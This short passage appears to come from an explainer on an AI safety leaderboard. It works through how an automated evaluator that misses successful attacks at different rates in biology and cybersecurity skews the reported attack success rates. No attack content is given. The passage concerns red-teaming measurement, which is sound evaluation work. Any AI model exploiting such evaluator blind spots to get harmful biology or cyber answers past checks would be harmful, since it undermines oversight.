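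The evaluator missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true success rate were 30% in both subjects and false alarms were negligible, it would report success rates of 20% for biology and 27% for cybersecurity. Because the leaderboard publishes the error rates, readers can see that a seven-point gap between those subjects might not reflect any difference in safety.
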